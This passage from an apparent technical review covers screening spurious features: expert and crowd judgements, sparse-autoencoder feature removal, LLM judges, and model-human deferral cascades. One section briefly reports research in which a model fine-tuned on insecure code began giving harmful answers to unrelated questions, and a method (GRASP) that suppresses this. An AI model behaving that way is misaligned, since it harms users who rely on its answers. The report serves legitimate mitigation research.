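If software outlines a group of 100 pixels, and 60 of them lie on a gallbladder that covers 80, the group scores 0.5, which is the 60-pixel overlap divided by the combined area of 120 pixels. Each pixel receives the average score of the groups that contain it, or zero if no group does, and the final result is the average over all pixels. If groups that each score 0.5 cover only half of the image, the result is 0.25. Four of the datasets have no marked regions and instead use a formula based on the specialists' criteria. In cosmology, these criteria refer to dense clusters of matter and empty regions.

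Jin and colleagues found that commonly used methods for grouping features scored poorly on the benchmark. An expert shown a feature that covers half an organ and a patch of background has little basis for accepting or rejecting it, unless someone first works out what it represents, as crowd workers can do for some image features. However, the benchmark does not test whether experts recognise spurious features. It would give a low score to a hospital's tag, because the tag matches no organ, but also to a real sign of disease that surgeons had never noticed.

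### Choosing what to predict

The label can also be misleading. Often the data do not contain the quantity that a project is meant to predict, so someone has to choose a recorded variable, called the target variable, to stand in for it. One well-known health-care algorithm used patients' future costs to represent their health needs. A feature such as insurance cover may have a stable link to costs and still be misleading about illness, and deleting features does not correct the label.

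In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2025) studied how people make this choice with a machine's help. Twenty students with some training in machine learning could combine up to 52 survey answers into a target measuring whether the COVID-19 pandemic had harmed students' academic performance or their social and emotional life. In one condition, they picked answers that seemed relevant and then saw how well a model could predict the resulting target. In the other, software proposed targets ranked by how well a model could predict them.

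| | Person proposes | Software proposes | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model (F1 score) | 0.737 | 0.773 | 0.034 |
| Share of relevant themes covered | 0.574 | 0.448 | 0.029 |
| Share of chosen answers that were relevant | 0.841 | 0.743 | 0.152 |
| Ease of reaching a satisfying target, out of 7 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 0.017 |

With the software's proposals, people found the task easier and obtained more accurate models of a narrower target.

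Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) followed this with a larger experiment under the same title. Forty-eight participants each used two of four interfaces and chose from 55 possible targets. One interface gave no recommendations. The other three ranked the targets by relevance, by model performance (measured as sensitivity), or by both. A language model estimated relevance by comparing the wording of each target with the stated goal.

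People without recommendations began with relevant targets but drifted towards those that a model could predict well, a tendency the researchers call performance bias. Their final choices were about 1.2 standard deviations less relevant than those of people who saw both rankings. Participants did not seem to notice the bias, since they described their choices as moderately relevant whichever interface they had used.

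It is partly circular to judge the choices by the same relevance score that two of the interfaces displayed. But Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated relevance from the participants' own judgements. A more serious limitation is that the participants were students, and the researchers expect experts might be less easily swayed by performance figures.

An expert screen has the same imbalance. A developer can tell a physician exactly how much accuracy the model loses on the training hospital's data if a feature is deleted, but cannot quantify the doubt about whether the feature will work elsewhere. If performance bias carries over to experts, physicians who see the loss first will keep too many spurious features, which is a further reason to record their verdict before showing it to them.

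### Agreement and hindsight

The same project also measured how far people agree on relevance. Before the 2026 experiment, four students each compared 30 pairs of possible targets for each of two topics and said which target in a pair was more relevant. Guo and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

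A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement among the students averaged 0.45 for mental health and 0.49 for academic performance. If chance agreement is 50%, two students gave the same answer for roughly three-quarters of the pairs. The language model agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another on mental health (0.44), and better on academic performance (0.64).

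These were judgements of relevance by students, and experts judging whether a link is spurious might agree more or less. Agreement is also hard to interpret when spurious features are rare. Take two experts with the error rates of the worked example, whose mistakes are independent:

- Each rejects 43 of the 200 features, but they both reject only about 17.
- They give the same verdict on 74% of the features. Chance alone would produce 66%, so kappa is only 0.23.
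- About 13 of the 17 features that both reject are spurious, or 76%, compared with 37% for one expert alone.

Two experts may still be useful when their agreement is low. The features they both reject are much safer to delete than those only one rejects, as long as the experts' mistakes are independent.

Hindsight also makes expert screening less reliable. In the ADHD study, the researchers could explain the model's use of a brain region either as a proxy or as a real sign of the disorder. A plausible explanation is evidence for a feature only if experts find such explanations more often for sound features than for spurious ones.

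Suppose an expert who knows the direction of each link can explain 95% of the sound features in the worked example and 80% of the spurious ones. The expert would then have explained 171 sound features and 16 spurious ones. The spurious share falls only from 10% to 8.6%, so the explanations hardly help.

Predicting the direction in advance is a harder test. If the expert predicts it correctly for 90% of the sound features and half of the spurious ones, the expert will be wrong about 18 sound features and 10 spurious ones, which gives a shortlist of 28 features, 36% of them spurious. History of asthma would be on the shortlist, because any physician would expect asthma to raise the risk of death. These rates are again invented, but Gennatas and colleagues use the same idea to rank disputed rules.

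### What experts know about the records

The best argument for using experts despite these errors is that they know things the data do not contain, such as why one specialist prescribed cimetidine.

Guo and colleagues describe a case in which child welfare workers used their knowledge to question a model's target variable. A screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was meant to predict the risk of maltreatment. Its developers used two recorded outcomes as stand-ins: whether a child later entered foster care, and whether someone referred the child again after the agency had screened out the first report. The workers objected that these outcomes reflect severe, long-term maltreatment, while their own priority was to find children in immediate danger. Accuracy tests would not have revealed this problem, because they measure the tool against the same two outcomes.

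Knowledge of how data were recorded depends on a person's job as well as their profession. For example, the clinicians who worked with Gennatas and colleagues knew what a low coma score means in a patient, but could not tell from the rules how the database scored patients with a breathing tube.

An expert's sensitivity is unlikely to be the same for all spurious features. Suppose that 10 of 20 spurious features come from habits on a physician's ward and 10 from the way the hospital's software stores values. The physician might catch nine of the ward features and three of the software features, or 12 in all. A second physician from the same ward would add little to that total. A database manager who catches nine of the software features would raise it to at least 18.

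### What users think of expert screening

In the experiment by Kornowicz and Thommes, users preferred expert involvement but did not rely on it more. Of the 216 participants, 109 could choose who selected the features of their advising model, once for a heart disease task and once for a football results task. They picked an expert and an algorithm together in 48% of the choices, an expert alone in 32%, and an algorithm alone in 20%. The preference for an expert over an algorithm was clear for heart disease (37% compared with 17%) but not for football (28% compared with 24%).

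To measure reliance, the researchers asked all 216 participants for their own answer first, paid them for correct answers, and showed the model's advice only when it differed. Participants switched to the model's answer in 45% of the 2,669 disagreements. The subject of the task affected how often they switched more than the selection method did, with rates of 54% for heart disease and 38% for football. Participants would have been more accurate if they had switched every time, since the model was right in 62% of the disagreements and their final answers were right in 47%.

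The model for each task used the same six features, regardless of how participants believed the features had been selected. The experiment therefore measures how the description affected users, not whether an expert's choice of features makes a model more accurate. Participants also stated their preference before they saw the features, so a carelessly screened model would presumably have been just as popular.

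## Screening the features that a neural network has learned

An expert can remove a named column such as "history of asthma" from a table. A model receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values, which can't be screened in the same way because the same pixel may show a bird in one picture and the water behind it in the next. Words are readable, but deleting "she" from a biography leaves many other hints of the person's gender.

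A neural network learns its own features from such inputs. Each of its layers turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces the prediction. A learned feature is a pattern in these activations, such as one that appears whenever a picture contains water. These features do not exist before training, so developers first train the network, then extract its features for someone to judge, and finally remove the rejected ones or retrain part of the network.

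### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

Reviewers can judge three kinds of unit:

- A neuron supplies one of the activations in a layer. Reviewers can look at the inputs that activate it most, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.
- A concept direction is a weighted combination of the activations in a layer. If x is the list of activations and v the list of weights, scaled to length 1, then x·v measures how strongly the concept is present. Developers usually find v by comparing examples with and without the concept, so they have to think of the concept first.
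- A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It splits them into a large number of directions without anyone choosing the concepts in advance.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε

Each v is a direction, treated as one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature for the current input. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training keeps ε small and penalises the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as activations in a layer.

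In an invented example, the activations at the word "she" in a nurse's biography might be 2.0 × v₁ + 0.5 × v₂ + b + ε, where v₁ responds to female pronouns and v₂ to the start of a sentence. Removing the first feature means subtracting 2.0 × v₁. The autoencoder does not label its features, so someone has to work out what v₁ means from the texts in which it is strongest.

### Crowd workers and 5,000 image features

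Singla and Feizi (2021), in *SALIENT IMAGENET*, had crowd workers screen the neurons of an image classifier. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers chose a network that others had trained to withstand small malicious changes to the pixels, because people find its neurons easier to interpret. Its second-to-last layer has 2,048 neurons, and the researchers ranked these for each class by

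importance = average activation on images assigned to the class × the neuron's weight in the class score

The researchers kept the top five neurons for each of 232 classes, giving 1,160 class-neuron pairs. For each pair, workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk saw the five images that activated the neuron most, along with heat maps and versions of the images that exaggerated the pattern. They also saw a definition and three pictures of the class. The workers judged whether the highlighted area was part of the main object, a separate object or the background.

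Five workers judged each pair, which counted as spurious if most of them chose a separate object or the background. The workers earned $0.10 per task, or about $8 an hour on average, so the 5,800 judgements cost about $580 before any bonuses and fees. They found 160 spurious pairs (14%) across 93 classes. For three classes, including "miniskirt" and "space bar", all five neurons were spurious.

Standard networks also relied on some of these patterns. For the class "drake", adding noise to the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered a standard network's accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to parts of the bird lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points.

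In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) asked workers the same question, at the same pay, about the other 768 classes. The workers judged 468 of the 3,840 new pairs (12%) to be spurious. The paper reports a total of 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000, two more than the sum of the two rounds.

Singla and Feizi tried several versions of the question they put to workers. They first described a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the label, but workers then called limbs spurious for dogs, because people can still recognise a dog with missing limbs. The final wording avoids this problem, but it has workers judge only whether a feature is part of the object, so water behind a duck counts as spurious even if the model will only ever see ducks on water.

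Singla and Feizi also warn that their method may miss signals not located in one part of the image, such as a person's gender or race. Some verdicts were close. For one neuron and the class "Alpine ibex", three workers thought the focus was on the mountain and two thought it was on the animal.

A verdict also applies only to one class. For a neuron that responds to flowers, the flower is part of the object in "daisy" but spurious in "monarch butterfly". Wang, Moayeri and colleagues found that 63.8% of the spurious features were part of the object for some other class. Deleting such a neuron from the whole network would reduce its accuracy on those classes, so a screen has to act on the link between a neuron and a class.

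The researchers used the verdicts to sort each class's images by how strongly the spurious features appeared, without deleting anything. Across 89 networks, accuracy was 10 to 30 points lower on the images with the weakest spurious features than on those with the strongest. They then retrained only the last layer of five networks, using the 100 images per class with the weakest spurious features. This narrowed the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on randomly chosen images did not close the gap.

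The training images and the measure of success came from the same ranking, so the experiment shows that workers' verdicts can influence a network, but not that the verdicts were right. Relying on a spurious feature also did not always improve accuracy on images that contained it. The body of a car is a spurious feature for the class "car wheel", but the networks were 54.2% less accurate on wheel pictures where it was prominent, because ImageNet also has classes for cars.

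### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues developed SHIFT, a method in which a person deletes features from a text classifier. They tested it on short professional biographies, using a linear classifier that took its input from the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The training set contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

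The method has four steps:

1. Software estimates how much the classifier's performance would change if each autoencoder feature were set to zero, and keeps the features with large effects. Here it kept 67.
2. A person interprets each feature, using the passages of general text that activate it most and the words whose probability changes most when it is removed. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted female-associated language.
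3. The developers set the rejected features to zero.
4. If they wish, they train the edited classifier further on the original data.

The table gives accuracy on the test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession on which the classifier was least accurate.

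| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

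Concept bottleneck probing trains a classifier only on how closely each text matches a set of named concepts. In the two rows with 55 removals, the units were chosen by calculating which ones contribute most to recognising gender, rather than by human judgement. This calculation needs labelled data that SHIFT does not use. The human choices did as well as the calculated ones on profession and much better in the worst group. Marks and colleagues planned to have people judge neurons too, but abandoned this because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

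Retraining on the biased data could have made the classifier rely on gender again through proxies, but its answers matched gender even less often afterwards. This is encouraging evidence for removing learned features, though it comes from one small model and one pair of professions.

The task was also unusually favourable to the reviewers, who rejected 82% of the features. In the earlier example of an expert screening 200 features, 96% of the deletions would have been right, instead of 37%, if 80% of the features had been spurious. The reviewers had also built the biased training set themselves. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove signals that nobody knows about in advance, but the experiment does not test it with reviewers who were unaware of the gender problem.

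Later work has mostly tried to make the procedure more efficient. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method, CircuitLasso, needed fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT on the same biographies.

### Blocking a concept during training

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned to use the unwanted signal. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks the signal while the model is learning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower dataset. According to Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, developers first identify a direction v that stands for the unwanted concept and then remove it from the activations throughout training:

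x′ = x − (x·v)v

For example, if x is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then x′ is (0, 4). The later layers never receive the first component, so training cannot teach them to use it.

In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) apply a similar idea to hospital discharge notes. Their model predicts which intensive-care patients will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. It might learn from templates, separators and standard phrases, which reflect how a hospital writes its notes rather than how ill the patient is.

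Mu and Chen trained sparse autoencoders on a medical language model, and a general-purpose language model classified each autoencoder feature as relevant or an artefact. During fine-tuning, the system subtracts every artefact feature from the activations, however weak it is. Fine-tuning updates only the layers after this point. The data comprise 49,832 notes, about 1,830 of them positive.

The baselines included ordinary fine-tuning, deleting the artefacts from the text itself, and two other ways of using autoencoder features. Mu and Chen report that their method improved on ordinary fine-tuning of the same medical models and was competitive with large general-purpose models. These results cover only held-out patients from the same database, so they don't show how well the method would work at a hospital with different templates.

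Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object to blocking a concept because developers have to know what the unwanted concept is, and because removing it also discards any legitimate use the model made of it. Their alternative, GRASP, leaves the concept in place but stops the model from becoming more dependent on it.

GRASP is partly a response to a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that the training examples all read as if a malicious author wrote them, and that the model learns this quality along with the code.

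GRASP fine-tunes the model once and finds the strongest single pattern in the resulting weight changes, described by an output direction u and an input direction v. It then discards this version and starts again, removing the pattern from every proposed update g:

g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

The term ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much the update would strengthen the pattern. In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, the method eliminated the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it reduced misaligned answers by a factor of about five.

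No one has to name the concept in advance, though Gilligan-Lee and colleagues note that developers can inspect the pattern before deciding whether to remove it. The method assumes that the unwanted signal is much the same in all examples and changes the weights more than the task does. A weak spurious link that affects only some examples would not meet these conditions.

### Language models as judges

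An autoencoder can produce more features than people will review. Mu and Chen's main version has 8,192 features. At Singla and Feizi's rates, five judgements of each would cost about $4,100 and take more than 500 hours, and physicians would charge far more than crowd workers. Mu and Chen therefore give a language model the passages in which a feature is strongest. The model writes a description of the feature, classifies it as an artefact or not, and suggests medical keywords. To prevent invented diagnosis codes, the model is restricted to codes that a database search returns for those keywords.

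*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human in SHIFT with a language model to compare autoencoders. The scores with and without the model's judgements had a correlation of 0.81. This suggests that the judgements made only a limited difference to the comparison, since the automatic selection had mostly picked features that the model judged interpretable anyway. The correlation does not show that the model's judgements were correct.

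Wang, Xu and Yang (2026) directly measured agreement with people in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*. In their system, one language model proposes yes/no features of texts, such as "contains a final game score". Two other models apply each definition independently, and the system rejects the feature if their agreement (Cohen's kappa) is below 0.70. It keeps a remaining feature only if that feature improves predictions on held-out texts.

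The researchers compared the result with an existing system in which a single language model both proposes the concepts and applies them. Average accuracy over ten tasks was practically equal (70.8% and 70.7%). A total of 232 people then rated the features. Of these, 194 applied the definitions to texts from two tasks, which gave these average kappas:

| Who applied the definition | Features screened for agreement | Features from the single-model system |
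|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people, sarcasm | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| People and a language model, sarcasm | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Pairs of people, science and technology news | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| People and a language model, science and technology news | 0.84 | 0.43 |

The figures for language models measure their agreement with the majority of the human raters, and a majority makes fewer errors than one person. This may partly explain why people seem to agree with the model more than with one another. Also, some features are simple text searches, on which any two machines give identical results.

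Features that require reading comprehension are a harder test. On five such features of the science and technology news, the two language models agreed with each other much more (0.75) than people did (0.39). Wang, Xu and Yang take this as a sign that the models share blind spots. If the errors of two judges are independent and equally common, an agreement of κ limits each judge's error rate η to

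η ≤ (1 − √κ)/2

An agreement of 0.70 then means that each judge is wrong about at most 8% of the texts, provided the judges don't share errors. The human agreement of 0.39 would allow an error rate of up to 19%.

The other 38 people rated whether a feature merely restated the answer. For example, the single-model system had proposed "mention of athlete or sports team" as a feature for recognising sports news, and its correlation with the label was 0.94. Such a feature is available when the model makes a real prediction, so it is not a leak, but a reviewer learns almost nothing from it about how the model reaches its answer. The screened features got better ratings on all ten tasks. For 1,000 texts, screening takes three to ten hours and costs $5 to $15, compared with $1 to $2 for the single-model system.

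All these kappas measure agreement on whether a feature is present in a text, not on whether its link to the outcome is spurious.

### Limits of removing a learned feature

Descriptions of learned features usually come from the inputs that activate them most. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues had workers check whether each feature's heat maps highlighted the same thing across the top 20% of images in a class, and 95.3% of the 5,000 class-feature pairs passed. They caution that the maps may be less reliable for the remaining 80%. A neuron that responds to water in the images that activate it most may also respond weakly to something else, and removing the neuron would affect both.

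One concept can also be spread across many features, as the 55 removals in the profession classifier suggest. If 50 equally strong features carry the same signal and a reviewer removes 80% of them, ten remain, and retraining could restore the whole signal by making their weights five times as large.

The features also depend on chance, because training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers and a different start produces different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained autoencoders on image models from different starts and paired the features whose directions were most similar. Removing a feature and removing its partner had nearly the same effect on the image model's output for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model and the number of features. When Li shuffled the pairs, the share was 0%.

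An expert's list of rejected features may therefore be of little use once someone retrains the autoencoder. Judgments about patterns in the data probably stay useful for longer. In the ImageNet study, the classes in which the absence of spurious features hurt one network's performance most were largely the same in other networks, with an average correlation of 0.69.

Information about a concept can remain in a model even when developers remove the right direction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measured how well a model's activations separated texts with and without a concept. Removing the concept's direction reduced this separation by an average of 66.3% across 472 combinations of concept and model, so about a third remained. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The average excludes cases in which removal did not reduce the separation at all, which included most of the concepts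 in two older models.

Autoencoders also miss some information. In Marks and colleagues' work, the unexplained remainder ε accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained specialised autoencoders on the same profession task and found additional features that a general autoencoder had left in this remainder. Mu and Chen deliberately pass the remainder on unchanged so that their model keeps clinical information the autoencoder missed, but this also keeps any templates or standard phrases the autoencoder missed.

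## How a cascade of model and human divides the cases

However carefully experts screen its features, a model still gets some cases wrong. A cascade takes those errors as given and divides the cases between the model and a person. The stages follow a fixed order, and the last one has to settle whatever reaches it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, write the output of a two-stage cascade as

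final decision = (1 − s) × model's decision + s × person's decision

where s is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it does not.

### Three forms of cascade

- Filter and confirm. The model settles every unflagged case as negative. A person reads the flagged cases and confirms or dismisses each one, as a nurse does with deterioration alarms.
- Deferral. The model settles the cases it can predict with confidence and leaves the others to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of online platforms, where an algorithm catches easily detected inappropriate content and human moderators screen the rest.
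- Safety net. A person reads every case first, and the model checks the ones that the person cleared. A flag at this point either raises the alarm directly or triggers a second look.

In a cascade, the model's decision is final for some cases, whereas a person who receives a model's advice may still decide every case. A judge who sees a risk score before each bail hearing still rules on all of them, so the score doesn't reduce the number of cases the judge reviews and matters only if it changes the judge's mind. The two arrangements overlap in practice, because a nurse who reviews an alarm usually knows that the model flagged the patient, so the flag also acts as advice.

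### What the second stage does to the errors

Let s₁ and f₁ be the model's sensitivity and false-positive rate. In filter and confirm, a case ends up positive only if both the model and the person flag it:

sensitivity = s₁ × s₂, false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Here s₂ and f₂ are the person's rates on the cases that the model flagged. If a flag from either is enough, the formulas become

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂), false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

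with s₂ and f₂ now measured on the cases that the model did not flag. If the two make their errors independently, the person's rates are the same in both groups.

Suppose the base rate is 1% in a set of 10,000 cases, and the model and the person each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. The model flags 90 of the 100 positives and 990 of the 9,900 negatives, so the person reads 1,080 cases. If the person's errors are independent of the model's, the person confirms 81 of the true flags and 99 of the false ones.

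| System | Cases people read | Positives caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Person alone | 10,000 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Person confirms flags, independent errors | 1,080 | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Person confirms flags, leaning on the model | 1,080 | 86 | 594 | 13% |
| Either can raise the alarm, independent errors | 10,000 | 99 | 1,881 | 5% |
| Safety net with a second look by another person | 10,900 | 98 | 1,079 | 8% |

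The reviewer who relies on the model confirms 95% of the true flags and 60% of the false ones. In the last row, the model flags 900 of the cases that the first person cleared, and a second, independent reader with the same error rates checks them.

The effect on precision is easiest to follow in odds, the number of true flags per false one:

odds after review = base odds × (s₁/f₁) × (s₂/f₂)

The base odds are 1 to 99. A flag from the model multiplies them by 9, and confirmation by an independent reviewer multiplies them by 9 again, which gives odds of 81 to 99, or a precision of 45%. Confirmation by the leaning reviewer multiplies them by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A reviewer who confirmed the same share of true and false flags would have a ratio of 1, which would leave precision unchanged and might lose some positives.

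The reviewer who relies on the model also catches more positives than the independent reviewer, 86 compared with 81. A hospital that tracked only sensitivity would therefore prefer the reliant reviewer, even though that reviewer adds almost nothing to the model's decisions.

Errors can be dependent even when the person never sees the model's output. Both may react to the same misleading sign, such as a low coma score in a patient with a breathing tube. Suppose that the person's overall rates stay at 0.90 and 0.10, but that the two verdicts have a correlation of ρ among the positives and among the negatives. The share of negatives that both flag is then

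f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

With ρ = 0.5, the false-alarm rate is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, which gives 545 false alarms instead of 99. The pair catches 86 positives, and precision is 14%, almost the same as with the leaning reviewer. If either one alone can raise the alarm, the same correlation lowers the number of positives caught from 99 to about 95.

The value of the second stage therefore depends on how much the reviewer's errors overlap with the model's. Testing the reviewer on a random sample of cases does not measure this overlap. A weaker reviewer with different evidence can be more useful than a stronger one who shares the model's errors. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.80, a false-positive rate of 0.20 and independent errors would confirm 72 true flags and 198 false ones, a precision of 27%. A nurse at the bedside can see things that are not in the record, while a physician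 who reads the same record as the model, and perhaps also chose its features, is more likely to repeat its mistakes.

### Chow's rule for passing a case on

A designer who uses deferral must decide which cases the model should pass to a human. The standard answer comes from C. K. Chow's work on recognising printed characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the optimal rule for a system that may decline to answer.

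Let p be the probability that a case is positive, let an error have a loss of 1, and let passing the case to a human have a loss of c. Calling the case positive is wrong with probability 1 − p, and calling it negative is wrong with probability p. The model should decide the case if the smaller of these probabilities is below c, and pass it on otherwise. For c = 0.2, the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the model calls a case positive if p is above 0.8, calls it negative if p is below 0.2, and passes on everything else. It treats a case with p = 0.88 the same as one with p = 0.96. If c is above 0.5, the model never passes on a case, because the smaller error probability is never more than 0.5.

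This version treats both kinds of error as equally serious, which is seldom true for rare diseases. In the worked example, a flagged case has only an 8.3% chance of being positive, so the rule with c = 0.2 would clear every flagged case without a human reading it.

Suppose instead that a missed positive is *a* times as bad as a false alarm, that reading a case is 0.2 times as bad as a false alarm, and that the reader is always right. Clearing a case unread then has an expected loss of *p* × *a*, measured in false alarms.

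- Reading a flagged case is worthwhile if 0.083 × a exceeds 0.2, so if a is above 2.4.
- Reading an unflagged case, which has a 0.11% chance of being positive, is worthwhile only if a is above about 178.

Filter and confirm is therefore the right form when a miss is between 2.4 and 178 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, nobody should read any cases, and above it, someone should read every case.

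### Comparing the model's error with the person's

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every case that the model passes on. Madras and colleagues show that this is equivalent to assuming that the human reviewer has the same expected loss on every case, but real reviewers are better at some cases than at others. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanoma without pigment and would pass such cases to a doctor who is even worse at them. The model should then decide despite its uncertainty. They also argue that, for fairness, a model should defer less often on patients from a group the doctor is biased against.

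They propose that the model learn when to defer by minimising the loss of the whole system:

L = Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) × loss of the model on case i + sᵢ × loss of the person on case i]

A designer can add a fixed penalty for each deferral to account for the person's time. If the person's loss is constant, the formula reduces to Chow's setting.

Mozannar and Sontag count each wrong answer as a loss of 1 and derive the best rule. The model should defer when its most likely answer has no greater chance of being right than the person's answer on that case. Two invented cases show how this departs from a fixed threshold:

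| Model's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Fixed threshold of 0.80 | Comparison of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.65 | Person decides | Model decides |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | Model decides | Person decides |

Training a model directly on this loss is computationally hard, because each decision flips abruptly between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to add "defer" to the list of possible answers. The model spreads a total of 1 over the labels and "defer". Write q for the share that each option receives, y for the true label and m for the person's answer. The training loss for one case is

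−log q(y) − [m = y] × log q(defer)

The bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise, so the loss always rewards weight on the true label, and also rewards weight on "defer" when the person was right. If e is the person's chance of being right, the best share for each label is its probability divided by 1 + e, and the best share for "defer" is e/(1 + e). In the first row of the table, the model's preferred label gets 0.70/1.65 = 0.42 and "defer" gets 0.65/1.65 = 0.39, so the model decides. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the optimal rule, provided the model is flexible enough.

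A simpler method is to train one model to predict the outcome, train another to predict whether the person will be right, and compare the two. This can fail if the outcome model is limited. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups, where the person is always right on the larger group and a straight line can separate the classes only in the smaller one. A linear model trained on everyone is fitted to both groups and doesn't separate the classes in either. A model trained together with its deferral rule can leave the larger group to the person and fit the smaller one.

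Learned deferral needs the inputs, the true outcome and the person's answer for each training case. Hospitals seldom have all three. If nurses have only read flagged patients, their accuracy on the others is unknown. If they saw the model's score first, their answers partly reflect the model. Rare events also make a person's sensitivity harder to estimate. A person who reads 1,000 random cases at a base rate of 1% sees about ten positives, and if they catch nine, the 95% interval for their sensitivity runs from about 56% to almost 100%. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method designed for missing expert answers.

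Madras and colleagues suggest pooling the answers of many decision-makers, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. Pooling gives more data, but the data describe an average reviewer, who may differ from the one on duty. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers: an accurate one with extra information, a strongly biased one and an inconsistent one. Learned deferral made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both. However, the simulated decision-makers did not get tired or change their behaviour in response to the model.

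### Language-model cascades that end with a person

Recent cascades often put two language models in front of the person, so that the cheaper one handles routine questions. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, used a model with 1 billion parameters, then one with 8 billion, then a human expert. After the small model answers a question, a language model judges whether the answer is correct, and the probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no" serves as the confidence. A regression fitted on 100 questions converts this into an estimated chance of being right. The thresholds are meant to minimise

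risk = P(wrong answer without referral) + λ_c × average computing cost + λ_a × P(referral to the human)

With λ_a set at 0.1, an error costs as much as ten referrals.

The table shows how much accuracy the two models together gained per unit of extra computing, relative to using the large model for everything. A value of 0% means no advantage. The ranges are standard errors.

| Questions | Small model checks its own answer | Large model checks it |
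|---|---|---|
| School science, easy | −4% ± 17 | +118% ± 16 |
| School science, hard | −5% ± 12 | +38% ± 14 |
| US medical licensing exam | −14% ± 9 | +6% ± 10 |
| Indian medical entrance exam | −5% ± 9 | −4% ± 9 |

The cascade helped only when the large model did the checking, and even then it made no measurable difference on the medical questions, where the confidence estimates were poor. In a simulation that included referrals, the full cascade accumulated less risk over 1,000 questions than either model with its own referral rule on three of the four question sets. It showed no clear gain on the fourth, the US medical exam.

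No person took part in that simulation. Fanconi and van der Schaar assumed that every referral returned the correct answer. Unlike Chow's rule, their system also refers a question when the confidence estimate is imprecise. If the large model's chance of being right is known quite precisely to be 50%, the system keeps the answer.

Hou, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems*, added a statistical guarantee. Their cascade answers multiple-choice questions about telecommunications using a small model on a local device, a larger model in a data centre, and a human expert, in that order. Two tests are applied to each model. The knowledge test measures how much the model's confidence varies between slightly different versions of the model or the prompt, and the confidence test measures its confidence in the answer. If the small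 model fails the knowledge test, the question goes to the larger model. If it passes the knowledge test but fails the confidence test, the question goes straight to the expert, because the question may be ambiguous. The expert also receives any question on which the larger model fails either test.

The designer picks a maximum rate α at which the system's answers may differ from the expert's, and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. Hou and colleagues try five thresholds for the knowledge test. For each, they start with the strictest confidence threshold and relax it step by step as long as

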